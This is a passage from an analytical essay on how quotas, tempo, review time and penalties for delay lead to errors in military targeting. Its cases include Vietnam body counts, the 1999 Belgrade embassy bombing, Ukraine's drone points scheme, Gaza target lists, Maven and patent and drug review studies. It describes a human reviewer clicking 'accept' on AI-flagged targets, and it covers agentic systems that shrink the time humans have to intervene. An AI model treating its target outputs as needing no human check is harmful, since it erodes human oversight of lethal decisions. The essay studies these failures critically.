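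A fixed quota can override this concern about mistakes in a way that credit per target can't. Suppose the officer with *P* = 20 works an eight-hour shift and would choose to complete about 20 files. A commander then demands 60 and makes clear that falling short will end the officer's posting. The officer now has eight minutes per file and a 5.7 percent chance of error on each, and so makes three or four mistakes in a shift despite caring about them as much as before.

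The example favors the officer by assuming that equally good candidates never run out and that more checking always finds more errors. When the good candidates do run out, a quota can also lower the threshold for approval. And in Belgrade, the review lasted for weeks without finding the error.

### The body count in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam fought a war of attrition without a stable front line, so they measured progress by counting enemy dead instead of territory gained. Officers learned that a high count helped their careers. Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general who became a political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in the war, and about two-thirds replied. Kinnard reported in *The War Managers* (1977) that 61 percent thought the body count was often inflated and 26 percent thought it was accurate within reason. Only 2 percent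 considered it a valid way to measure progress.

The respondents gave these opinions after a lost war, when it was easy to blame the statistics of Robert McNamara, a former defense secretary. But many of them had commanded the units that did the counting, and admitting that those units inflated their reports reflected badly on them. The survey is therefore strong evidence that the body count was unreliable, but weaker evidence on whether the demand for high body counts changed whom soldiers killed, which matters more for targeting.

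The US 9th Infantry Division fought Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. It reported 10,889 enemy dead and 748 captured weapons, or about one weapon for every fifteen bodies. The division's defenders said that troops who kill from helicopters or at night often can't recover weapons. But an Army inspector general's review in 1972 concluded that the operation may have killed between 5,000 and 7,000 civilians. If that is roughly right, many of the reported deaths were real, but the dead were civilians. Inflated reports mislead headquarters, but rewarding body counts regardless of who was killed also removes a reason to hold fire.

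The analogy with a targeting cell is loose. Soldiers in the delta counted the dead after the killing, which often happened without a file or formal approval. Permissive rules about whom they could shoot probably mattered at least as much as the count.

### Two thousand targets for Yugoslavia

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Serbian violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Many of its leaders hoped the bombing would take only a few days, and the alliance had prepared for a short campaign. Its master target file held 169 targets on the eve of the campaign, according to *The Air War Unfolds*, Lambeth's (2001) chapter in a history published by the American research institute RAND. By the end of the first month, as many as 80 percent of strikes were against fixed targets that aircraft had already hit. Aircrews complained about risking their lives "to turn bricks into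 powder".

In another chapter, *Friction and Operational Problems*, Lambeth writes that General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander, put planners under intense pressure to propose 2,000 targets, more than twice the roughly 976 on file when the war ended in June. Lambeth blames this pressure "in considerable part" for the campaign's most notorious mistake.

On the night of 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had nominated the target. In July, its director told Congress that the intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). The CIA had the street address but needed coordinates. In mid-April an officer checked three maps, none of which showed the headquarters, and then estimated its position with a land navigation technique that gives only an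 approximate location. The officer picked a building about 300 metres from the right one.

That building was the embassy, which had moved there in 1996. American databases still placed it at its old address, about four miles away, although US officials had visited the new one. Staff who searched for protected sites near the target therefore found none.

The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, and nobody at any of them asked how the officer had found the building. Reviewers at the US European Command and the Joint Staff then compared the coordinates with a database entry that contained the same coordinates, so the check could only confirm them. Tenet said "everybody assumed someone else would validate it".

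One intelligence officer, who had no role in the nomination, nearly stopped the strike. He remembered that the headquarters was a block away and telephoned a targeting officer in Naples on 4 May to say so, not knowing that the building was on the strike list. He found more evidence that evening but left for two days of training before he could pass it on. When he returned, he learned that the strike was set for that night. By the time he reached someone in Naples, the aircraft was on its way, and the people who took the call thought he was describing a different but still legitimate target.

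### Whether the goal caused the embassy error

The hearing does establish pressure for targets. Representative Heather Wilson asked whether there had been pressure or repeated requests to nominate more, and John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, answered "Yes". Tenet added that the military command had indicated in March that it was looking for targets, and that CIA staff had then begun working with it to find some.

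This demand seems to have drawn in people who didn't normally do such work. The CIA had never before put together a complete target nomination by itself, and it had no written procedure for doing so. Lambeth attributes the nomination to the agency's Counter-Proliferation Division, which had no particular expertise in Yugoslavia or in targeting. The agency's Balkan specialists played only a peripheral part, according to the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo*. It is hard to see why the CIA would have broken with its usual practice in the middle of a war if there had been enough targets.

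The link from the demand to the missed checks is much weaker. The reviewers had about three weeks, and no witness described a meeting cut short or a check skipped to save time. The faulty database entry was three years old. An officer with no deadline could have used the same technique, and the same reviewers would probably have failed to ask about it. Tenet told Congress that the agency would not "hide behind excuses such as stretched resources or time pressures". His refusal to use time pressure as an excuse doesn't prove that there was none, but the rest of the testimony doesn't describe any at the point where the reviews failed.

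Nobody mentioned the figure of 2,000 at the hearing. Lambeth cites no source for it or for the claim that it caused the error, and doesn't say when Clark set it. American intelligence officers had begun considering the procurement headquarters in March, when the campaign was at most eight days old. The figure could have prompted the nomination only if Clark set it almost as soon as the campaign began, although it could have added to the pressure later. The record therefore links a general demand for targets to the CIA's unusual nomination, but it doesn't establish that the goal of 2,000 caused the failure of review.

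NATO's approval process was generally more than a rubber stamp. The alliance's political leaders took over a month to approve an attack on one of the Yugoslav president's villas, and the Dutch refused to allow the bombing of his palace because it contained a Rembrandt. For the procurement headquarters, reviewers asked whether the target was lawful and how to limit the damage, and they chose to strike at midnight because a sports facility was nearby. Evidence could have changed their answers to those questions. But their only evidence that this was the right building was a coordinate, so their approval was nominal on that point, however seriously they took the others.

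Tenet's testimony best fits Holmstrom and Milgrom where it describes database maintenance, which had little to do with Clark. Tenet said that keeping databases up to date was widely seen as "low visibility, unrewarding, and unappreciated", and was often the first activity that managers cut when resources were tight. For too long, he said, the agency had moved people from this work to current operations. The databases were also built "to catalog targets, not non-targets". An analyst who entered a new missile depot produced something a commander might use, but nobody would count the entry of an embassy's new address, and for three years nobody made it. This neglect of uncounted work developed over years without any numerical goal, which suggests that quotas are only one cause of it, and perhaps not the most important.

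The aftermath also shows how uneven the penalty for an error can be. Swan (2000), in *CIA-Embassy*, reported for Voice of America that the CIA dismissed one employee and disciplined six others eleven months after the strike. China had repeatedly demanded punishment. If the building 300 metres from the headquarters had been a private clinic, the Yugoslav government would have complained, but the CIA's director probably wouldn't have explained the map work in public. In the worked example's terms, *P* was high because of who owned the building, which the officer who plotted the coordinates didn't know.

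### Points for drone crews in Ukraine

Ukraine's military has gone further than any other in assigning an explicit value to each hit. Under a programme that began in 2024, drone units upload video of their strikes, analysts check the footage, and the units receive points to spend on drones and other equipment in a state-run online marketplace. By late 2025, the published values included 40 points for destroying a tank and 12 for killing a soldier, up from 6. Killing a Russian drone operator earned 25, and using a drone to capture a soldier alive earned 120. Officials have revised the values several times to steer crews towards the targets they most want hit.

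Ukraine also has a monthly goal for Russian losses. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had run the programme as digital minister, said in January 2026, soon after becoming defence minister, that the goal was 50,000. He put the video-confirmed figure for December at 35,000. The aim is to remove soldiers faster than Russia can recruit them, which is close to the American theory of attrition in Vietnam. The goal applies to the armed forces as a whole, and Fedorov did not announce a quota for each unit, but a unit that wants more drones has a strong reason to keep scoring.

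Video deals well with the main weakness of Vietnam War body counts, which was that a lieutenant could add deaths to a report and nobody could check. Ukrainian crews need footage of every kill they claim. The programme also gives commanders quick and fairly reliable information about which drones and tactics work, and it sends equipment to the crews that use it best.

Crews still adapt to the rules of the points system. Some Ukrainian soldiers have complained to journalists about disputes over who made a hit and about crews that strike disabled vehicles again for the points. These repeat strikes waste drones but do little other harm, since the targets are still Russian military vehicles. Most strikes take place near the front line, where there are few civilians and the crew watches the target before attacking. A points system would be much more dangerous in a crowded city, where it is hard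 to identify the person on the screen.

### What confirmation after a strike can correct

Kosovo is an unusually thorough test of strike videos because NATO checked its claims on the ground. Tanks had become the popular measure of success, but General Joseph Ralston, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that the daily tank count "had nothing to do with reality", since Serbian forces didn't need tanks to drive people from their homes.

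Just after the war, the Pentagon announced that NATO had destroyed around 120 tanks. An American-led survey team then searched the attacked sites and found 14 wrecked tanks, plus 12 self-propelled guns that a pilot could have mistaken for tanks. Lambeth recounts that analysts later combined cockpit video, satellite images and pilots' reports and concluded that 93 tanks had been hit. The true number may well be closer to 93 than to 14, because the team reached some sites three months late and Serbian troops had hauled damaged vehicles away. But Serbian troops had also built decoy tanks out of milk-carton material, which looked real on video until they collapsed. Some decoys held containers of water that warmed in the sun and imitated the heat of an engine.

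A team of 200 people with access to classified sources checked aircrews' claims of just under 2,000 hits on mobile targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue*. Ukraine's analysts handle many times that number of claims every month. They have a video for each one, which must help a lot, but they can't send a survey team behind Russian lines.

Even perfect footage would show only that the weapon hit what the crew aimed at. The bombs that struck the Chinese embassy landed exactly where the planners intended, so a video of the strike would have shown a success, and a points system would have rewarded the unit. Discovering the mistake required information from outside the targeting process about who occupied the building. Footage also can't reveal that an analyst has wrongly identified a man as a militant, because his death looks the same on video either way.

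Crews also decide what to upload. Footage of a successful attack earns points, while footage of a farmer killed by mistake earns nothing and may start an investigation, so the archive will leave out some mistakes unless every recording is collected automatically. Crews also get no points for rightly deciding not to strike. One exception is taking a prisoner, which earns 120 points, ten times as many as killing a soldier. Ukraine could reward captures because, unlike most kinds of restraint, they can be filmed.

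Confirmation can still improve targeting if investigators use it to find errors as well as to award credit. In the worked example, this raises the chance that an error is discovered, which raises *P*. Investigators would need evidence beyond a clip of the explosion, such as interviews with neighbours, hospital records or the name of the person who actually died. Their findings would come too late to protect the people hit in the first strike.

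### Whether commanders can do without the numbers

Commanders have a serious reply to these criticisms. An air campaign uses up targets, and planners have to know how many they will have next week so they can arrange aircraft, weapons and crews. When NATO ran short of targets in 1999, it sent pilots through air defences to bomb rubble. Hamre also defended the search for more targets on humanitarian grounds, because Serbian forces were driving Albanians from their homes and NATO wanted more ways to make the Yugoslav government stop.

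In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the problem comes from rewarding the measure, so an employer can keep records of output and still pay a flat wage. A commander could likewise use the target count to plan sorties and keep it out of evaluations. This is difficult to sustain in a hierarchy because officers notice what their superiors ask about every morning. A belief that the count matters, like the one in Israel's target directorate, can change behaviour whether or not anyone wrote it into a rule.

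The difference between a forecast and a quota shows in what happens when the targeting cell falls short. Suppose the cell was expected to find 100 targets and reports only 40 sound ones. The figure of 100 was a forecast if the commander cancels sorties, but a quota if the commander sends the cell back to find 60 more by the evening, even if the staff called it a forecast.

After the embassy bombing, Tenet wanted people who knew a city personally to sign off on each target package there. Hamre pointed out that the military had processed 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War, and that nobody could arrange such sign-off for every target in a war of that size. He was right, but a distinction he had already drawn for the committee solves much of the problem. Few things look like an oil refinery, he said, whereas an office building in a city is easy to confuse with the one next door. Reviewers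 can therefore approve targets like refineries quickly and spend their time on buildings that are easy to misidentify.

A quota that only counts targets gives a refinery and an office the same value. An officer with a number to reach will take the refineries first, which does no harm until they run out and offices have to fill the same quota at the same pace. On 12 April 1999 the Pentagon announced that NATO had destroyed all of Yugoslavia's oil refineries, and in the middle of that month a CIA officer used three maps to look for the procurement headquarters. The dates alone don't prove a connection, but a campaign running short of targets would probably move from obvious ones to doubtful ones.

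## How strike tempo sets the time for each review

A targeting cell has a limited number of working hours to divide among its files, so the pace of a campaign limits how closely reviewers can examine each target. This is true even if the reviewers are honest and the army does not reward them for producing targets.

### Minutes per target

If every file gets an equal share of the staff's time,

minutes per target = reviewers × working minutes ÷ targets

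If 20 reviewers each work ten productive hours a day, they have 12,000 minutes for review. At 1,000 targets a day, that leaves 12 minutes per target. If the same 20 people carry out three separate checks, such as vetting, legal review and the collateral damage estimate, each check gets an average of four minutes.

With the same staff, the cell could spend five minutes on each of 900 clear cases and 75 minutes on each of 100 doubtful ones. This works only if someone can recognize a doubtful case in five minutes. In 1999, the file that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade looked routine to everyone who reviewed it.

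Rejections also use up time. Suppose the commander wants 1,000 approved targets a day. A cell that approves 95 percent of proposals has to review about 1,053 and has 11.4 minutes for each, while a cell that approves half has to review 2,000 and has six minutes for each. Reviewers who become stricter therefore have less time for each file, unless the commander accepts fewer targets.

In Gaza, the Israeli army's list of suspected militants reached as many as 37,000 names, and one officer estimated that he spent 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, reviewing the whole list would take about 206 staff hours, or one ten-hour day for 21 people. At an hour per name, 300 people working ten-hour days would need about 12 days. If a commander wanted the same 300 people to finish in one day, they would have less than five minutes per name. The list and the staff are the same in both cases, so the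 shorter reviews result entirely from the pace the commander wants.

An army doesn't need to review a whole list before the first strike. Israeli forces struck an average of 429 targets a day in the first 35 days of the war. Reviewing each one for an hour would have taken 43 people working ten-hour shifts. The target directorate had hundreds of officers and soldiers, though they had other duties, such as finding new targets and tracking approved ones. They would also have had to review more targets than the army struck, and an hour may be too short for a difficult case. These figures don't prove that the army could easily have spent an hour on each target, but they make it hard to argue that the number of targets alone forced anyone to decide in 20 seconds.

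### Why backlogs grow so quickly

Dividing hours by targets gives the average time per review, but files don't arrive at an even pace. A rocket barrage may expose a dozen launch sites in a few minutes, and then nothing new comes in for an hour. The reviewer can't use that quiet hour to review files from the next barrage.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes what follows. In the simplest model, files arrive at random moments for a single reviewer, and some take much longer than others. The load, *ρ*, is the share of the reviewer's time that the work requires on average. A file then waits, before its review begins, for an average of

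*ρ* ÷ (1 − *ρ*) × the average review time

| Load | Average wait, in review lengths | Average wait if a review takes 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 48 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 1 hour 48 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 3 hours 48 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 19 hours 48 minutes |

The wait rises steeply because of the term 1 − *ρ*, the reviewer's spare capacity. Raising the workload from 90 to 95 percent of capacity adds about 6 percent more work but halves the spare time to absorb a sudden rush, so the wait roughly doubles. At 100 percent and above, the backlog grows without limit.

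Waits are shorter in large teams. If 20 reviewers share one queue at 95 percent load, the average wait is only about three-quarters of the time one review takes, because somebody is usually about to finish. The single-reviewer figures apply when every file has to pass one person, such as the only lawyer on the shift or the only analyst who knows the town.

Shortening each check is much easier than a cell's other options for handling a long backlog, because a reviewer can do it alone and without permission. The cell could ask for more reviewers, but trained analysts with security clearances are hard to find during a war. It could ask for fewer proposals, but the commander would have to agree. It could also let the files wait, but everyone would see the delay.

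In the model, shortening each check greatly reduces waiting. At 95 percent load, cutting a 12-minute check to 11 minutes lowers the load to 87 percent and the average wait from 228 minutes to 74. Cutting the check to six minutes lowers the wait to about five minutes. The reviewer sees the shorter wait during the same shift, but any resulting mistake may never be discovered. A commander who sees an empty queue may then send more files, which would return the load to 95 percent and make the shorter check the norm.

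A brief check of fresh evidence can be safer than a long review of old evidence, because a file that waits four hours may describe a house that a family has since entered. But unless the target is likely to move, the cell can do the long review first and take a last look just before the strike.

### What faster software is said to achieve

Software could relax these limits by doing part of the work. The best-known claim, that 20 people with Maven could match the 2,000-person targeting cell of 2003, comes from the XVIII Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco (2024) reported it in *Building the Tech Coalition* after a research team interviewed corps members and contractors and watched one of the exercises. These start with simulations and end with units firing live rounds at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell, as C4ISRNET noted, had to cover a wide area and many targets during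 an actual invasion.

The people who run an exercise know what every target really is, so they could count the wrong choices. But Probasco gives no error rate for either cell and doesn't define the "performance" that the corps matched. Army leaders hope that units will eventually make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split these decisions evenly, they would have 72 seconds for each. Probasco doesn't explain how anyone would judge the quality of the decisions.

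General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, assessed its progress by targeting efficiency. This was a sensible way to manage software developers, who might otherwise have built features no soldier needed, but it didn't measure how often the cell picked the wrong building. The soldiers did watch for some kinds of error. When the weather changed and an algorithm performed worse, they noticed and worked with the developers to improve it.

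Published figures for Maven's output have since grown. GZERO Media (2026) reports that, according to Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on the programme, the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and 5,000 afterwards. A cell of 20 people, each working ten productive hours a day, would have 12 minutes per target at the lower figure and 2.4 at the higher one. It would need 100 people to keep 12 minutes per target at the higher figure.

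It isn't clear what "process" means here, and other Maven figures are just as hard to interpret. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the more than 1,000 targets that US forces struck on the first day of the 2026 Iran campaign as ten times what was possible before Maven. Yet John Hamre says the military processed 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War. The two figures may not be comparable, since several strikes can hit one target. Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the first-day total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

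CSIS also asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigor. It gives no measure of rigor but quotes a plausible reason. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the programme, said that before such tools existed, his people spent 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If software collects the data, analysts could handle many more targets and still think about each one for as long as before.

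Cukor's percentages also limit that argument. Suppose a target used to take 100 minutes of staff time, 97 for collecting data and three for analysis. If software collected the data instantly, the same staff could handle 33 times as many targets and still spend three minutes analyzing each. If they handled only ten times as many, they would have ten minutes for each instead of three. But CSIS reports that computer vision brought a tenfold increase in speed and, citing an anonymous official, that language models added a further fivefold increase. The combined fiftyfold increase leaves two minutes per target. The reduction from 2,000 people to 20 is a hundredfold and leaves one minute.

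These numbers are rough. Cukor was estimating in an interview, many of the 2,000 may never have handled individual targets, and software now does some of the analysis. But taken at face value, the claims imply that people now spend less time judging each target than they did in 2003.

Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that in military tests, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The system has very likely improved since. CSIS describes the improvement as dramatic but gives no newer error rate. Such tests also cover only part of the reviewer's job, because they measure whether the software can tell a truck from a tree, and the reviewer has to find out whether the truck is carrying rockets or flour.

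Manson told GZERO Media that the process was now moving so fast that people were losing the ability to cross-check. She described an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is one man's experience, and speed may not fully explain it, because he had also come to trust the system.

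Weapons supply still limits the pace of strikes to some extent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that artillery units with faster targeting will soon run out of ammunition unless the army speeds up resupply too. A force that can strike only 400 targets a day has no urgent need to approve 5,000, and its reviewers could spend the extra time on the files most likely to be used. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose using similar software to speed up both ammunition supply and air sortie planning, which makes military sense but would remove a limit that gives reviewers time.

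Tempo may rise further as software takes over more of the steps between detection and decision. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that delegation between agents raises the tempo, leaves a person less time to intervene and gives that person more to supervise. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices but did not study how well people can supervise such systems, which they left for later research, so this part of their argument is still untested.

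### Patent examiners with less time

No army seems to have published data relating the time spent on each target to later mistakes. The best causal evidence on rushed approval comes from the US Patent Office. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) covers 1.4 million applications that about 9,000 examiners decided between 2002 and 2012.

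The office expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the federal pay grades, and each promotion cuts the time allowed for each application by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same examiners through these promotions, so differences between strict and lenient examiners can't explain the results. Within each technical field, supervisors assign applications more or less at random, so promoted examiners don't receive better ones.

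The table shows the hours the office allows for an application in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and the rise in the grant rate across all fields.

| Pay grade | Hours per AI application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7, in percentage points | Same, controlling for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
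| GS-12 | 31.6 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 13.5 | 5.0 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 25.3 | 16.1 | 7.7 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 19.0 | 10.8 |

Frakes and Wasserman found that halving patent examiners' review time raised the grant rate by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the calculation. They estimate that if every examiner had as many hours as those at the GS-7 pay grade, the patent office's grant rate of 68 percent would fall by about 14 points.

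The likely mechanism is that an examiner must by law grant an application unless they set out reasons for rejecting it, and finding those reasons takes time. Rejections for obviousness take the longest, because the examiner has to find several earlier documents and argue that any competent engineer could have combined them. As examiners had less time, they made fewer of these rejections and found a smaller share of the earlier documents themselves, relying more on those the applicant had supplied.

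Owners renewed the extra patents behind the higher grant rate less often, and later inventors cited them less. This suggests that many were weak, rather than good inventions that examiners would otherwise have wrongly rejected. Frakes and Wasserman had no independent verdict on whether each patent was valid. They assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly.

One rival explanation is that examiners grow lax over time. An earlier study by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat found that more experienced examiners granted more patents, but it compared different examiners at a single point in time and had no data on promotions. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners and found that the grant rate jumped at each promotion but didn't keep climbing in between. At the top grade it fell, and by the fifth or sixth year it was two points below its first-year level.

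A more serious complication is that the last two promotions in the table also let examiners sign off some or all of their work without a senior colleague's review. Those two promotions account for 5.8 of the 10.8 points in the figures that control for experience, and 5.5 of the 19 in the simpler figures. They also reduced examiners' time, so nobody can cleanly separate the two causes. Grant rates also rose at the promotions that left supervision unchanged, although the first two increases are too small to rule out chance after controlling for experience. Time pressure very probably raised the grant rate, but perhaps by less than the headline range suggests.

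In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation* (2020), Frakes and Wasserman studied patents on secondary features of drugs and again concluded that examiners with too little time were granting weak patents.

### Drug approvals close to a deadline

Patent examiners have a budget of hours for each file, while reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a deadline. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency substantial fees in exchange for a promise of quick decisions, with a target of deciding 90 percent of new drug applications within ten months. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the agency approved shortly before its deadlines with other drugs.

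In the first version of the study by Carpenter's team, 14 percent of the drugs approved near a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of the others. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter conceded that the team had left out "four or five" black box warnings, the agency's most severe, but replied that many were also missing from the FDA's own records. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks*, the corrected figures were 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5 percent of 226 others. Carpenter also published the raw data and a 151-page memo. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, responded by letter, and a spokesperson said the agency hadn't yet had a chance to review the new analysis.

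The correction reduced the ratio from nearly five to three. A gap of that size would rarely arise by chance, but it rests on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few disputed warnings could change it considerably. More fundamentally, nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review and is more likely to run up against the deadline, so it might have caused safety problems however long the FDA had taken.

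A larger follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) again found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that those drugs had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. The study didn't resolve the problem of difficult drugs, but research on a different kind of deadline helps address it. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea surge in December, at the end of each month and just before national holidays. December had 18.64 percent of approvals, more than twice what it would have if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths.

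Christmas has nothing to do with how dangerous a drug is, so the drugs themselves are less likely to explain the pattern. But reviewers choose which files to finish before the holiday, so the evidence is weaker than a randomized trial. The surges occurred without explicit quotas, and Cohen and colleagues think regulators were rushing to meet informal production benchmarks. If so, a targeting cell might hurry before a weekly briefing even if no commander had set a quota.

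An approval process can be shortened without rushing the review. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) is more hopeful and cites newer research on changes in FDA procedure. Much of the time a drug takes to reach patients is spent outside the review, so an agency can cut that time without shortening the review itself. Cukor defends Maven with the same kind of argument, which holds as long as the people in charge don't use all the saved time to increase output.

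### What carries over to targeting

The patent study gives good reason to doubt that professionals can check just as well in less time. Examiners still had more than ten hours per application even in the simplest fields, and cuts from that level changed their decisions. Reviewers in a targeting cell may have minutes or seconds. The 9 to 19 points cannot be extrapolated to them, since the relationship between time and error could be quite different at that scale, but the effect is unlikely to disappear.

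Patent examiners and drug reviewers also have help that a targeting cell lacks. The patent applicant answers the examiner's objections, sometimes over several rounds. Doctors report side effects after a drug goes on sale, and the FDA can add a warning or withdraw the drug. Nobody speaks for the people in a house that an analyst has proposed as a target, and a strike can't be reversed. Knowing this may make military reviewers more careful than patent examiners, at least while they have time to be. But some haste is easier to justify in war, because a late strike on a rocket launcher may result in many deaths, which is seldom true of a late patent.

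The most important difference is that the Patent Office grants a patent when nobody has time to finish the file, while a targeting cell that strictly followed the duty to verify would not approve the strike. A shortage of time would then reduce the number of strikes. The patent results apply to cells that in practice approve unfinished files, as some Israeli officers described doing in Gaza, where a man on Lavender's list remained a target unless somebody found a reason to remove him.

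## How penalties for delay and refusal shape decisions

An officer with plenty of time to read the whole file may doubt that the building is a rocket workshop and still approve the strike. Approval is in the officer's interest if wrongly refusing a target brings them more trouble than wrongly approving one. Basic decision theory shows how strong this effect can be, and the US campaign against Islamic State left an unusually detailed record of both kinds of trouble.

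### The approval threshold

Suppose the evidence gives a probability *p* that a target is valid. Approving an invalid target costs the approver *F*, refusing or delaying a valid one costs *R*, and right decisions cost nothing. These are costs as the approver feels them, such as a reprimand, a lost promotion or a bad conscience. On average, approving costs (1 − *p*)*F* and refusing costs *pR*. Approval pays when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

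*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *R*)

| Cost of a wrongful approval | Cost of refusing or delaying a valid target | Approval pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |

In the bottom row, the officer does best by signing a file that has an 85 percent chance of being wrong. If every file that arrives is at least 10 percent likely to be right, the officer signs them all, so the approval is nominal however carefully the officer reads.

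The threshold also determines whether checking is worth the effort. Suppose a file has a 60 percent chance of being right, and a phone call would either raise that to 85 percent or lower it to 20. A bad answer would stop the strike if the threshold were 50 percent, but if it were 10 percent, the officer would approve either way and the call would only take up time.

The formula optimistically assumes that refusing an invalid target brings no penalty. A commander often sees only that a strike didn't happen and can't tell whether the refusal was right. If every refusal brings a penalty of *R*, approval has the lower expected penalty when *p* > 1 − *R* ÷ *F*. When *R* and *F* are equal, this change lowers the threshold from 50 percent to zero.

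*F* also shrinks when errors rarely come to light. If the penalty for a wrongful approval is 20 times the penalty for a delay and every error comes to light, the threshold is 95 percent. It falls to 50 percent if one error in 20 comes to light, and to 10 percent if one in 180 does. Nobody in a targeting cell calculates this, and no army publishes its *F* and *R*. The formula is useful mainly for showing what to look for, which is how severe the penalty for delay is and how often anyone is penalized for a mistake.

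### What delay cost in the war against Islamic State

*R* can include lives. For example, a truck speeding towards 20 allied soldiers might carry a bomb that would kill them all, or it might carry a family of four who would die in a strike. With *F* at four lives and *R* at 20, the threshold is 17 percent. A commander who cared equally about everyone involved might therefore fire on fairly weak evidence, although the law would still require reasonable grounds for treating the truck as hostile.

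The US-led coalition that bombed Islamic State, or ISIS, from 2014 had many such cases, because it relied on local forces to fight on the ground. At first only high-ranking generals could approve many of the strikes, and 74 percent of sorties returned without dropping a weapon, according to a RAND history cited in a 2021 New York Times series (reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page). Slow approval can't explain all of these, since aircraft on patrol often find nothing to hit. But commanders worried about losing targets. USA Today reported that waiting for higher headquarters could mean missing a key leader or a stockpile of the group's cash. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued in The Washington Times (2016) that "timid and feckless" policies were delaying the defeat of a brutal enemy.

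The coalition moved strike approval down the ranks in stages. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported an early stage, in which the authority to accept a risk to civilians passed from the head of US Central Command to the commander of the task force fighting ISIS, or his deputy. That commander, Lieutenant General Sean MacFarland, gave strike approval to the one-star generals who oversaw the strike cells in Baghdad and Erbil, the operations centres that directed most airstrikes. His successor, Stephen Townsend, gave it to colonels in late 2016. According to the magazine, there were not enough approvers to cover every hour of the day until then.

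Delegation doesn't necessarily weaken review, because more approvers can spend more time on each file and shorten the queue. But it also moves the decision closer to the fighting, where the approver may be hearing allied troops ask for help over the radio. *R* feels much larger there than at a distant headquarters, while *F* is the same or smaller.

During the 2017 battle for the Syrian city of Raqqa, US forces often had only minutes to assess a target and look for civilians because fighters of the Syrian Democratic Forces, the coalition's partner on the ground, were calling for airstrikes while pinned down by snipers. The partner force was shrinking and often preferred to have a whole building destroyed rather than lose more people searching it for one sniper. These findings come from a RAND study based on more than 80 interviews, which is summarized in Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently's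 *Civilian Casualties*, an essay republished by a Syrian monitoring group. RAND said it was not accusing anyone of violating the law of war, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022).

But the study also traced some of the danger to earlier choices. The coalition had encircled the city, which made it harder for civilians to leave, and had done too little beforehand to break up ISIS defences. ISIS fighters could keep falling back into crowded districts, and the next urgent call for a strike would come from there. The people who planned the battle could have addressed these problems, which were beyond the control of anyone with only minutes to assess a target.

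### Self-defense claims at Talon Anvil

In Syria, people below the rank of colonel had the authority to strike. A secret strike cell called Talon Anvil, run by the Army's Delta Force, worked around the clock in three shifts from 2014 to 2019, at times with fewer than 20 people. A senior official told the New York Times that the decision to strike effectively fell to the senior enlisted operator on shift, usually a sergeant.

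For an offensive strike, Talon Anvil still had to confirm that the target was hostile and look for civilians, which often meant keeping a drone overhead for hours. Strikes in defence of allied forces under imminent threat had far fewer restrictions. Two former members of the task force that ran Talon Anvil said that in early 2017 the cell began to claim self-defence for nearly every strike, even for targets miles from any fighting. One of them said the reasoning was that if the cell could hit an enemy position on the front line, it could also hit the same kind of position 100 miles away, because that position might one day be on the front line. The classified rules warned against using self-defence in this way.

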